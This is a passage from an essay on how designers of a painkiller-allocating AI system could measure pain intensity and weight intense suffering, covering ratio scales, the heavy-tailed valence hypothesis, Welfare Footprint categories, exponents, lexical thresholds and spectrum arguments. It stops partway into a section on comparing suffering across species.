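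- An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, yet 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a zero that means "none". Four kilograms is twice as heavy as two, and still twice as heavy in pounds.

V needs a ratio scale. If the scores showed only an order, a nurse could write 30 for agony instead of 10 without saying anything false. The designer with k at 1 would then get 150 for the hospital and 100 for the pharmacies, and would switch to the hospital. If the scores had equal steps but an arbitrary zero, someone could add 2 to all of them. The designer with k at 2 would then get 720 for the hospital (5 × 12²) and 900 for the pharmacies (100 × 3²), and would switch to the pharmacies. A ratio scale only allows multiplying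 every score by the same number, which never changes which delivery has the higher V.

To say that one pain is twice as intense as another, we need a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Pain has a natural zero, the absence of pain, but equal steps are harder to establish. Doctors often use a scale from 0 for "no pain" to 10 for the worst possible pain. A patient who said 4 yesterday and says 8 today is in more pain, but her pain is twice as intense only if the steps are equal, and she hasn't been told to make them equal. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) note that doctors can often manage with the order alone, because they compare the same patient's scores over time. Economists who average wellbeing scores also need the steps to be equal. Defenders of equal steps argue that people space their answers evenly by default, because that makes the answers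 easier to understand. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, 56% of participants said they did this, though the questions were about overall wellbeing, not pain.

In a thought experiment from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, an experimenter starts with a person in no pain and adds pain in tiny amounts. The experimenter counts one step each time the person notices a difference, until the person notices no further change or loses consciousness. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use this to argue that a wide range of feeling would be a fact about the person rather than a product of the scale used to measure it. The steps can serve as a unit, and their count as a ratio scale, only if each step adds the same amount of pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that people may instead notice pain getting worse only when it rises by a constant percentage. If that were 10%, 48 further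 steps would make the pain about 97 times as intense as it was at the first step.

### What each method assumes

The simplest method is to ask people to rate their pain, which assumes that they all use the scale in the same way. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) surveyed 1,604 people who had cluster headaches, which are attacks of severe pain on one side of the head. On average, they rated the attacks 9.7 out of 10. Those who had also given birth rated labour 7.2, and those who had had kidney stones rated them 6.9. The painkiller designers gave kidney stones a 10, as might a patient who had never felt anything worse. If k is 2, replacing the 10 with 6.9 cuts the weight of each patient's agony by more than half.

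Researchers can avoid rating scales by asking how much time people would give up, or how long they would put up with a milder pain, to escape a worse one. Animal welfare researchers Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton describe a study of women who were in labour or had recently given birth. The women preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and eighteen hours at 1 to two hours at 9. In each choice, multiplying the rating by the hours gives the same total for both options, so the women treated the higher ratings as more than proportionally worse. The method assumes that each hour counts the same, which may be false if pain wears people down or distorts their sense of time.

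Health economists also offer people gambles. A patient might choose between an hour of headache for certain and a treatment that will probably leave her with no pain but could cause an hour of agony. If she is indifferent when the chance of agony is 1 in 100, they usually conclude that agony is 100 times as bad for her as the headache. This assumes that she gives a 1% chance a weight of exactly 1%. If she treats it as though it were 2%, agony is only 50 times as bad.

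Trades and gambles measure how much people want to avoid a pain, which may differ from how intense it feels. A woman who prefers two hours of pain at level 5 to one hour at level 10 may feel the stronger pain as three times as intense. She could also make the same choice if she felt it as exactly twice as intense but minded it more than twice as much. Tomasik, in *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, concedes that it is unclear how to define raw intensity apart from judgements of how good or bad an experience is. He suggests ratings, brain activity and trade-offs as possible measures, but these could give different results.

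For animals and infants, observers have to rely on behaviour and physiology. They assume that a stronger response means a stronger feeling, but even if that's true, they can only rank the feelings, not tell how much stronger one is than another. *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* describes an experiment on rainbow trout that had just exercised to exhaustion. Twelve hours later, 88% of those left in the water were alive, compared with 62% of those held in air for 30 seconds and 28% of those held in air for 60 seconds. A minute out of water does more damage than half a minute, but the death rates don't show how much worse it feels.

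Schuck-Paim and colleagues also collect several human studies that give numbers. Some of the ratios below follow from their figures by simple division.

| Pains compared | What people did | Worse pain as a multiple of milder pain |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and mild low back pain | Traded years of life for relief | 12 |
| Severe and mild chronic pain | Made similar trades on paper | 6.5 |
| Severe and mild chronic pain | Made similar trades face to face | 1.7 |
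| "Excruciating" and "just noticeable" cancer pain | Judged intensity or distress | 19 |
| "Excruciating" and "just noticeable" pain after surgery | Judged intensity or distress | 63 |
| Hardest and mildest electric shocks | Judged the pain | Over 3,000 |
| Worst and mildest pain from contact heat, 43–51°C | Judged the pain | 4,000 to 25,000 |

The figures for cancer and surgery come from curves in which distress rises as a power of the category's number. Schuck-Paim and colleagues take ratios of 94 and 496 from the same curves, but they start from category 1, one step below "just noticeable", the mildest category they name. If the mildest pain is close to zero, dividing by it gives an enormous number, whether or not the worst pain was terrible. This probably explains much of the size of the laboratory figures too. So a designer learns little from the ratio between the worst pain and the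 faintest, and would do better to compare pains that the system will encounter, such as kidney stones and a headache.

### Does intensity rise steeply near the top?

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that ordinary rating scales fail to capture most of the range of human feeling. Their heavy-tailed valence hypothesis is that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people have them often enough to matter for policy. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and a heavy tail means that extremes are more common than on a bell curve. If someone reads a 0–10 scale as a ratio scale, with 1 as the mildest pain, the worst pain they can record is only ten times as intense as the mildest.

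They tested the idea with a 2019 survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After removing 13 probable bots, they had answers from 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Each person rated their worst pains on a slider from 0 to 10, then wrote how many times worse the most painful experience was than the second most painful. Of the 77 people who gave clear answers about pain, half said at least twice as bad, and a quarter said five times or more. Among the 65 people whose slider scores were consistent, the median was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the next, a ratio of only 1.2. Of these people, 86% described a larger ratio than their scores implied.

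The figure of "100 times" is extrapolated from "twice". If each pain is half as intense as the one above it, six or seven steps cover a 100-fold range, since six halvings give a factor of 64 and seven give 128. That seems few for everything between agony and a pinprick. But nobody asked the respondents about the lower steps. Someone whose pains had intensities of 20, 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 would also say that her worst pain was twice as bad as the next, yet it would be only 20 times as intense as her mildest.

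Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from a bell curve or from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The lognormal distribution fitted the survey better in every case. This counts against the bell curve, though the answers would also have had a long tail if a few respondents exaggerated.

The sample was small and consisted of people with a master's qualification who did paid tasks online. Memory is a more serious problem. People judge a past pain largely by its worst moment and its end, so adding a milder stretch to a painful procedure can make them remember it as less painful. Schuck-Paim and colleagues warn that such biases may be large enough to hide the real differences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that someone sure of her worst pain may pick her second-worst almost at random from the next dozen, which would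 make the ratio too large. They also worry about how people use numbers. The slider comparison excluded twelve respondents because they scored their second-worst pain above their worst, and "ten times worse" may be a figure of speech.

Some choices in the survey worked against the hypothesis. The analysis left out five people who said that their worst pain was at least 100 times as bad as their second worst. Respondents also used the slider first, so someone who had just entered a 10 and an 8 may have felt obliged to say that the worst pain was 1.25 times as bad.

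Other support comes from scales whose makers tell users to read them logarithmically, so that each step multiplies the intensity by the same factor. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If the same rule holds across the whole scale, a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1. Justin Schmidt, who ranked insect stings by how much they hurt him, suggested that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and that ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. These rules are some evidence because they reflect what people who have experienced the pain believe, but nobody derived them from measurements.

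Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that ratings have a "kink", which would reconcile their survey with the evidence for equal steps. People may space their answers evenly up to about 8, then fit everything worse into the last two points because they have used up most of the scale. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy advise analysts to check whether a result still holds if the step from 8 to 10 is as large as the step from 0 to 8. In the painkiller case, agony would then score 16, and the designer with k at 1 would get 80 for the hospital, still less than the pharmacies' 100. The two researchers also think that intensity may rise another tenfold between 9 and 10. Agony would then score 90, and the same designer would get 450 for the hospital. She would send the shipment there without giving intense pain any extra moral weight, because agony would be so much more intense than she had assumed.

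There is fairly good evidence that the rating scale is somewhat compressed at the top, since the women in labour and the survey respondents both treated high ratings as more than proportionally worse than lower ones. The evidence for the figure of 100 is much weaker.

### Counting hours by category

The Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates the suffering of farm animals, doesn't use numerical scores. It sorts unpleasant feelings, including hunger and fear, into four categories by how much they disrupt attention and behaviour. Its *Pain Intensity Categories* defines them roughly as follows.

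- Annoying pain is a discomfort that the sufferer can ignore most of the time. It doesn't stop an animal from playing or keeping company.
- Hurtful pain is on the sufferer's mind most of the time. The animal still eats and explores, but less, and ordinary doses of painkiller work.
- Disabling pain takes priority over nearly everything else and prevents most enjoyment. Relief takes stronger drugs or higher doses.
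- Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a few seconds, as in severe burning. Only anaesthesia or unconsciousness may end it.

Researchers divide an experience into stages, estimate how long each stage lasts, and assign a probability to each intensity category. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions*, they mark each piece of evidence, such as a change in behaviour or a response to painkillers, as consistent or inconsistent with each category. Suppose a fracture causes a hen ten hours of pain, and the researchers judge from the evidence that the pain is 60% likely to be Disabling and 40% likely to be Hurtful. They count six hours of Disabling pain and four of Hurtful pain. If 70% of the flock have the fracture, the average hen has 4.2 hours of Disabling pain and 2.8 of Hurtful pain.

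Sometimes these counts are enough to rank two practices. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that when electrical stunning works properly, the average chicken spends 62 seconds in Hurtful pain, 70 in Disabling and 1 in Excruciating. When slaughterhouses set the equipment to limit damage to the carcass, the figures rise to 68, 156 and 70. The second practice causes longer pain in every category, so ranking the two doesn't require deciding how much worse one category is than another.

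Some comparisons require deciding how much worse one intensity of pain is than another. If birds in one system have 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain and birds in another have 5 hours of Disabling pain, the two are equally bad only if an hour of Disabling pain is 200 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute leaves that judgement to its readers because it knows of no evidence that would settle it.

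The total can depend more on the chosen conversion rate than on anything else. Schuck-Paim and colleagues imagine an animal that spends ten minutes in each of the four pain categories. If Excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain, the total is equivalent to between 1.8 and 167 hours of Disabling pain. At least 90% of that total comes from the ten Excruciating minutes, so an error in their length would change it far more than an error in the length of the other thirty.

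Adding up minutes of pain without weighting them by intensity is still a choice about weights, because it counts every minute equally. *Unexpected global response to WFF study on trout slaughter* includes an estimate that a trout killed by exposure to air experiences 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain, with a range from 1.9 to 21.7 minutes. That estimate is useful as a count of minutes, but an AI system that used it to measure how bad the pain is would treat a minute of the most intense pain as no worse than a minute of moderate pain.

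### Counting the same judgement twice

A designer who wants to score each hour of suffering with a single number could base the scores on the trades people say they would make. Suppose she surveys people and finds that they would accept up to 100 hours of discomfort to avoid one hour of agony. She scores an hour of discomfort at 1 and an hour of agony at 100. She also believes that intense suffering deserves extra weight, so she raises each score to the power k, with k set to 2. Her system now counts one hour of agony as equal to 10,000 hours of discomfort, although nobody in her survey accepted that trade.

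Suppose agony feels ten times as strong as discomfort, and people would accept 100 minutes of discomfort to avoid one minute of agony. Their choices already give agony more weight than its felt strength alone would. The designer can either square the felt strengths or use the ratios from people's choices and leave the exponent k at 1. If she squares those ratios, she counts people's extra dislike of intense pain twice.

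| Source of the scores | Discomfort | Agony | k | Hours of discomfort as bad as one hour of agony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strong the pain feels | 1 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| The rate at which people trade | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| The rate at which people trade, then squared | 1 | 100 | 2 | 10,000 |

Double counting can change what the system does. Suppose a mild headache counts as discomfort, and the shipment can treat either the five hospital patients in agony or 2,000 people who would get it from pharmacies for headaches. At the rate people accept, the hospital scores 500 and the pharmacies score 2,000, so the system sends the shipment to the pharmacies. With the double count, the hospital scores 50,000 and gets the shipment instead.

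Sometimes a designer cannot tell whether she is making this error. The curve for pain after surgery roughly cubes each category's number, so "excruciating" pain is rated 63 times as high as "just noticeable" pain. Setting the exponent k to 2 squares that ratio, to about 4,000. This adds a moral judgement that the curve lacks if patients were reporting how strong the pain felt, but the curve already includes some of that judgement if they were reporting how much they minded it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe the curve as one of "intensity/distress", which could mean either.

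The Welfare Footprint categories carry a similar risk. The Welfare Footprint Institute's table defines them partly by how much an individual would give up for relief, from almost nothing for Annoying pain to its own life for Excruciating pain. This is harmless if the categories only rank pains. But a designer who turns them into numbers by asking what people would trade for relief should not then raise those numbers to a power just because intense pain is hard to bear.

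Squaring a trading rate of 100 gives 10,000, and a designer may intend that result if she believes morality should give agony more weight than sufferers themselves do. She can check by deciding, before she looks at any formula, how many hours of discomfort she thinks are as bad as one hour of agony. If her answer is 100, she should choose the scale s and the exponent k together so that they produce 100. If she copies k from a colleague, she needs to copy the scale too, because a k of 2 that gives 100 on a scale of felt intensity gives 10,000 on a scale built from trades.

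## How much extra weight intense suffering should get

Suppose the painkiller system now serves a whole country, and this year's stock can relieve either 1,000 hours of pain at intensity 100 or 1,000,000 hours at intensity 1. The scores come from a ratio scale, so the agony feels a hundred times as bad as the mild pain, but the designers still have to decide how much worse it is morally.

The oldest answer is that a pain's badness is proportional to its intensity. Bentham multiplied a pain's intensity by its duration, which amounts to setting k at 1. The agony then scores 100,000 and the mild pain 1,000,000, so the system relieves the mild pain. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, thinks the natural view is that one set of pains is worse than another if it contains more pain.

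Other people think badness rises faster than intensity:

badness = hours × s^k, with k above 1

With k at 2, the agony scores 10,000,000 and the mild pain 1,000,000, so the agony takes priority. The two tie at k = 1.5, where 100^k equals 1,000. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld holds that the urgency of preventing suffering rises faster than the suffering's intensity. He would choose far more than four hours of a fairly intense pain over one hour of a pain four times as intense. With k at 2, sixteen hours of the weaker pain would be as bad as one hour of the stronger. If someone refused to accept a second of torture at any price, Tomasik would treat the refusal as an extremely strong but finite preference.

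A lexical threshold requires two totals instead of one. If the threshold is 50, the system adds up the badness of all hours at 50 or above and, separately, of all hours below 50. It compares options by the upper total and uses the lower total only to break ties. Mild pain counts only toward the lower total, so preventing agony takes priority over preventing any number of hours of mild pain.

| Rule | Hours at intensity 1 that are as bad as 1,000 hours at intensity 100 |
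|---|---|
| k = 1 | 100,000 |
| k = 1.5 | 1,000,000 |
| k = 2 | 10,000,000 |
| k = 3 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Threshold at 50 | No number is enough |

Defenders of thresholds put them in different places. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) discusses one at unbearable suffering, while the philosopher Justin Klocksiem puts his much lower, between discomfort and "genuine pain". Joseph Mendola and Richard Ryder have defended views that always give priority to whoever is suffering most at any moment. Every intensity is then in effect a threshold, so one second at intensity 101 would take priority over all 1,000 hours at intensity 100.

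Raising intensity to a power also gives extra weight to differences between milder pains. With k at 2, a pain of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a pain of 10, and a pain of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a pain of 1. A designer who wants extra weight for agony alone could keep badness proportional to intensity up to 50 and count each point above that a hundred times. An hour at 100 would then score 5,050 (50 + 5,000). A thousand such hours would score 5,050,000, so the agony would still outweigh the milder pain, while an hour at 10 would be only ten times as bad as an hour at 1. But the designer would have to decide where the curve bends, a choice that a power doesn't require.

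### Pain that nobody would agree to

People often accept mild pain in return for something they want. A runner with sore legs keeps going for a medal, and would say during the race that the pain was worth it. Tomasik observes that someone in intense enough pain might not accept more of that pain in return for any amount of pleasure, "at least not in the heat of the ..."

Vinding describes unbearable suffering as suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, argue that others should respect a victim's judgement that nothing could make up for what she is going through. Some victims cannot make this judgement, because they are too distressed or belong to a species that cannot think in this way. Knutsson and Vinding still regard it as a serious moral problem in itself that these victims are undergoing something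 terrible they have not accepted. Severe suffering can also destroy a life by taking away the people or projects that someone cares about most.

People in agony may be poor judges of what it is worth to escape it. Pain probably evolved in part to make animals respond to threats immediately, so what a patient would give to end a kidney stone attack may be a better measure of how strongly the pain drives her decisions than of how much it affects her overall welfare. A month later, she may think a good holiday would have made up for it. But it isn't clear why her later judgement should take priority, since by then she is relying on memory and no longer has to bear the pain.

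Lack of consent also doesn't distinguish intense pain from milder discomfort. A pig cannot consent to an itch, and nobody thinks that this puts the itch above a threshold. Knutsson and Vinding avoid this by limiting their argument to severe suffering, but then the threshold depends on severity rather than consent. Vinding adds that a constant pain may be bearable at first and become unbearable later. A system that scores each hour separately by its intensity will give the first hour and the thirtieth the same score.

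The argument from consent is still the best reason for giving agony extra weight, but it supports a curve that steepens near the top, or a threshold there, more than it supports a k of 2. People readily consent to pains of intensity 1 and intensity 2, so the argument gives no reason to treat the second as four times as bad as the first.

### Mild pains in separate people

Taurek claims that suffering does not add up across people, on the grounds that if a million people each have an hour of mild pain, nobody has an hour of agony. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, makes a related point about measurement. One person with $100 has as much money as a hundred people with $1 each. But a pain of intensity 100 is not made up of a hundred mild pains, so it is not obvious that a hundred mild pains are as bad as one pain of that intensity.

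A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog makes the same case from physics. A single gamma ray can knock loose an electron that a trillion low-frequency radio waves never will, and a trillion raindrops at 20°C will never reach the temperature of a plasma bolt at 10,000°C. The commenter adds that agony involves different nerve fibres and brain circuits from a speck of dust in the eye. These differences show that mild pains never turn into agony, which nobody disputes. But enough raindrops can flood a town without getting any hotter, and the differences don't rule out that enough mild pains could be as bad in total as agony.

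The argument also depends on how the hours are divided among people. A million hours is about 114 years. If ten people are in constant mild pain for more than eleven years each, each of them suffers a tenth of the total, and the argument is much weaker. Yet V gives those ten people the same score as a million people with an hour each. A designer who finds the argument convincing therefore needs a rule that considers each person's total, which raising k doesn't do. She must also explain why she adds up agony across people, since a thousand people in agony for an hour each don't share one experience either. Vinding answers that it may be reasonable to add pains of the same intensity, but not pains of very different intensities.

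### The spectrum argument

The best-known argument against a threshold starts with the 1,000 hours at intensity 100, then repeatedly lowers the intensity by 1 and makes the pain last ten times as long. Most people would say that 10,000 hours at 99 is worse than the starting point, and that 100,000 hours at 98 is worse again. After 99 such steps, the intensity is 1 and the pain lasts 10^102 hours. If every step makes things worse, that much mild pain is worse than the agony at the start.

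Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out the claims behind an argument of this kind.

- Finite Spectrum: a finite series of intensities runs from torture down to a sore hangnail, and each is only slightly lower than the one before.
- Tradeoffs: however long a pain lasts, some much longer time at a slightly lower intensity is worse.
- Transitivity: if one pain is worse than a second, it is also worse than anything the second is worse than.

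Together they imply that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. A designer who sets k at 2 already accepts this kind of conclusion, since she thinks more than 10,000,000 mild hours are worse than 1,000 hours of agony. So the argument doesn't count against a high k, but it is a serious problem for a threshold at 50, which implies that no number of hours at 49 is as bad as one hour at 50.

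The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks the argument gives strong reason to doubt Transitivity. But rejecting Transitivity to avoid the argument's conclusion would be awkward for a machine. Bentham's Bulldog describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has what it started with and three pence less, and it can repeat the cycle until it runs out of money.

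Pummer argues that giving up Transitivity would not solve the problem. He compares every pain in the series with the same two years of torture. A long enough period of torture is worse than those two years. If so, an even longer period of slightly less intense pain is plausibly worse than them too. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a long enough hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture, without relying on Transitivity. To avoid that conclusion, someone has to say that enough pain at one intensity is worse than two years of torture, while no amount at a barely lower intensity is. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it implausible.

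Bentham's Bulldog gives an argument that makes the threshold even harder to defend. Suppose we replace a ten-minute pain just above the supposed threshold with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that each last one second less, and repeat this until each pain lasts only a second. We then replace every one-second pain with a ten-minute pain just below the threshold. This last swap seems to make things worse, since each victim's pain is only imperceptibly weaker and lasts 600 times as long. A defender of the threshold has to deny that it does, or deny that one of the earlier swaps made things worse.

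Comparisons between whole lives raise a similar difficulty. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that lexical views about good lives imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or that the ranking of populations is radically incomplete.

### Vinding's replies to the spectrum argument

Vinding rejects some spectrum arguments because they describe the cause of a pain instead of the pain itself. One version starts with a day of burning at 500°C, then goes to ten days at 490°C and a hundred at 480°C, and ends with 10^45 days at 50°C. But anyone who spent a few days at 50°C would feel far worse than uncomfortably hot, so someone who defends a threshold can agree that the last case is worse than the first. Vinding is right about this version, but the argument works just as well if scores for how the pain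 feels replace the temperatures.

His other replies describe how a threshold could exist. In one, taken from Klocksiem, pain increases gradually but crosses an abrupt threshold. Nearly everyone already accepts one threshold like this, since they think a barely unpleasant moment is worse than any number of neutral ones, even though it feels almost the same as a neutral one. Vinding suggests that genuine pain may likewise be a new dimension of badness. Discomfort might come from one brain circuit and genuine pain from another, and the threshold would lie where the second circuit first becomes active.

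This makes a threshold easier to understand, but it gives priority to the wrong thing. The faintest activity in the second circuit would outrank any amount of discomfort, even though faint genuine pain is nothing like the torture that people who find a threshold attractive usually have in mind. They could have the new dimension start at a higher intensity, but the mildest pain above that line would raise the same problem.

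A different reply relies on a distinction that Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, takes from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On a strong view, any amount of agony is worse than any amount of mild pain, while on a weak view this is true only of agony above a certain amount, such as three seconds of torture. On the weak view, a sequence can run from one stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torture without any item being worse than the previous item repeated any number of times. Mayerfeld's own threshold has this form, since it requires both a certain intensity and a certain duration.

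Vinding is right that no single step in this series makes an unlimited difference. But the torture gets longer in his series, whereas it gets less intense in Pummer's. As long as the ranking is transitive and ranks every pair, the weak view still implies a jump between two barely different intensities, where some number of hours at the higher one is at least as bad as any number at the lower.

A designer could get a weak threshold by letting the badness of mild pain level off as the hours mount up. Suppose n hours of mild pain score

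50,000 × n / (n + 50,000)

The total stays below 50,000 however large n gets. If agony is proportional, 1,000 hours of it score 100,000, and no number of mild hours can match that. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the badness of a speck in one person's eye can't depend on whether people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs. The painkiller system would have a similar problem, because its choice would depend on where administrators drew regional boundaries. A single national system scores the million mild hours at about 47,600 and treats the agony. But if ten regional systems each handle a tenth of both groups, each scores its mild pain at about 33,300 and its agony at 10,000, so all ten treat the mild pain.

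Vinding answers that each extra mild pain could add as much badness as the last when people compare it with similar pains, and add less only when they compare it with worse ones. This partly answers the objection about distant galaxies, but the regional systems are comparing mild pain with agony, so they would still disagree with the national one.

Vinding prefers the reply that "worse" can be a matter of degree, so nobody has to identify a single level as the cutoff. Simon Knutsson has developed this idea with many-valued logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If a hundred steps lead down from unbearable suffering to mild discomfort, it might be true only to degree 0.01 that each level is lexically worse than the next, true to degree 0.05 that it is lexically worse than the level five steps down, and fully true that the top level is lexically worse than the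 bottom one.

This is probably the most believable account of what people mean when they call torture incomparably worse than a headache. It is less useful to a designer, because the system has to pick one option. If the system applies the threshold wherever the degree is above 0.5, the jump returns at the fifty-first level. If it treats the degrees as probabilities, even a degree of 0.01 creates a small chance of unlimited priority, which can override everything else.

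### Small chances of agony

A real system can never predict with certainty which pains it will cause or prevent. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks to argue that enough headaches can be worse than a death. Most people think it better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Most also think it better for five million people to run that risk than for them all to have a day-long headache. It follows that the headaches are worse than the death. The same reasoning applies to agony if people would run a tiny risk of it to avoid a headache, as they do when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers.

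*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that uncertainty threatens to make lexical rules irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The painkiller system could fail in all these ways. If it gives agony priority only when agony is certain, the rule almost never applies. If any chance of agony triggers the rule, the system can't send out a van of headache tablets, because the van might crash. A cut-off of one in a million would allow the trip. But the system could then approve ten million trips with a risk of one in two million each, which would leave an average of five people in agony.

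Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, replies that a system can compare expected amounts of extreme suffering. He imagines a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, and a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number of beings able to suffer extremely is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the small beings take priority. By the same reasoning, the van should go if the tablets prevent more agony than the trips cause. They might, because a few of the headaches will be much worse than they look.

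This keeps the system from freezing, but mild pain still counts for nothing unless the options tie exactly. It also makes the ranking depend on rare measurement errors. If more than one in a thousand of the million "mild" hours are really agony, relieving the million hours prevents more than 1,000 hours of agony, and the system reverses its choice. A system with k set to 2 has almost the same problem, since it reverses at about nine in ten thousand.

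### Whether people can judge very large numbers

The judgement that no number of headaches could be as bad as torture involves enormous numbers, which people handle badly. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Someone who cannot feel the difference between a million headaches and a billion will probably underestimate how bad a billion would be. One way to check the judgement is to shorten the torture instead of adding headaches. Someone who is sure that a day of torture is worse than any number of headaches may be less sure that one second of torture is worse than a lifelong headache.

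Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, points out that such studies compare different numbers of victims of the same harm, not a mild harm with a terrible one. He also thinks that people who feel fine fail to grasp how bad agony is, and quotes the torture victim Jacobo Timerman, who called it "a pain without points of reference". Some lexical judgements clearly don't come from misjudging numbers. For example, someone can understand how much ugly art there is, and think it is bad, but still believe that no amount of it is as bad as extreme suffering.

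The evidence on whether outsiders underrate severe conditions is mixed. Health economists have found that the public tends to rate severe health conditions as worse than patients do, and that the gap widens with severity. This doesn't refute Vinding, because many of those patients have had time to adapt, which a person under torture has not. But it does mean that nobody can assume the two errors cancel out, or say which is larger. Designers would do better to rely on cases with numbers that people can picture, such as one person's hour of agony compared with a headache for everyone in a full stadium.

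### Whether extra weight repeats the intensity

If a score of 100 already means that a pain feels a hundred times as bad, a critic may wonder what the exponent adds. People who favour k = 2 may just be remembering how awful agony is, which the score should already reflect. Double counting with scores based on trades is one way this can happen.

The exponent k is sometimes a legitimate way to convert scores from one scale to another. People rate how strong a pain is differently from how unpleasant it is. As a stimulus gets stronger, unpleasantness rises slowly at first and then more steeply than felt strength. If the scores measure strength, a k above 1 may simply convert strength into unpleasantness, and researchers could in principle measure how large k should be.

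Mayerfeld, by contrast, accepts that many hours of a weaker pain can contain more suffering in total than one hour of a stronger pain, but still thinks the one hour is worse. This is a moral claim that the scores don't already include. A designer can find out which view she holds by asking whether she would still want k = 2 if the scores already fully reflected how unpleasant each pain is. If she wouldn't, she should improve the scale and leave k at 1.

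### When long mild pain outweighs short agony

Under any finite k, a mild pain can outweigh agony if it lasts long enough. It can also outweigh agony through its effect on the rest of a life. A chronic pain may make most moments more bad than good, so that the life as a whole contains more bad than good, while a brief agony need not do so, however severe it is.

Even a pain that is tolerable at most moments can prevent pleasure. Farmers keep broiler breeders, the parents of chickens raised for meat, so hungry that the birds put off more enjoyable activities. Chronic fatigue syndrome can make a social life impossible. A slightly stiff neck probably doesn't interfere with anything else, so multiplying its intensity by its duration captures how bad it is. Duration therefore matters more once a pain is severe enough to interfere with living, and a formula that only multiplies intensity by hours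 leaves out this added harm.

V can account for lost pleasure through H, provided that the system records it. Suppose one patient has pain of intensity 5 for 5,000 waking hours, and another has pain of intensity 100 for fifteen hours. With k at 2, the first patient's pain scores 125,000 and the second's 150,000, so the second patient gets priority. But if the chronic pain also deprives the first patient of ten units of happiness an hour, her total loss with w at 1 is 175,000, and she gets priority instead. A system that tracked only pain would still put the second patient first, which would be wrong by its own designer's standards.

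Surveys offer limited help in finding the right formula. Some people say they would put up with a severe illness for a certain time but would rather be dead than have it for longer, which suggests that severity and duration interact. In a choice experiment by the health economists Marcel Jonker and Richard Norman, most respondents chose as if they added severity and duration, and a minority as if they multiplied them. The experiment's design may have affected this result. Still, a formula that fits the average answer may fit few individual respondents.

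### What each choice commits a designer to

A designer who sets k at 1 must accept one patient going through an hour of surgery without anaesthetic, at intensity 100, if this spares 101 people an hour of mild headache. If her system keeps leaving people in agony to spare many others trivial discomfort, either k is too low or the scale is compressed at the top. She should check the scale first, because raising k to make up for bad scores would also distort comparisons between mild pains.

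With a high k, nearly all of the total badness comes from a few extreme scores. Raising one score from 100 to 110 adds 21% to its badness if k is 2 and 61% if k is 5. A designer should worry if the system's choices change whenever the top scores move within their margin of error. She should also work out how much mild harm the system would tolerate. With k at 5, it would let all eight billion people alive have a mild pain for about seven weeks to prevent 1,000 hours of agony. With k at 10, even a lifetime of constant mild pain for everyone would not outweigh those hours. Vinding notes that a steep enough curve can amount to a lexical threshold in practice, and a designer may create one by accident.

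If a designer chooses a threshold for intense suffering, somebody has to decide where to set it. If it is set at 50, for example, she can test it by raising one patient's score from 49 to 51 and seeing whether a million other people lose their treatment. Patients and hospitals who learn where the threshold is will have a strong reason to report pain just above it. She should also check how often the total suffering below the threshold has determined a decision. If it never has, the system is ignoring any amount of mild pain, except as a sign of possible agony. Vinding argues that relieving mild suffering helps sustain a commitment to relieving intense suffering, but this is a stronger reason for nurses to do it than for an AI system.

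She could instead use the threshold to limit what the system does to people, and a finite k to decide whose pain it relieves. Ohlsson's Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs, which Knutsson and Vinding describe, is a limit of this sort. It forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable in ways that lead to someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. The system could then treat a million headaches before a few cases of agony, but could not torture anyone to cure the headaches. It would still need a rule for actions that only risk such harm, such as sending out a delivery van that might crash.

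## Comparing suffering in humans, animals and digital minds

So far the painkiller system has treated almost only people. If a farmer asks it for painkillers for hens with broken legs, its designers have to decide how a hen's pain compares with a person's. People often answer with a single number, such as a tenth, and in doing so can confuse three different questions.

- Is the hen sentient? In V, p is the probability that she is.
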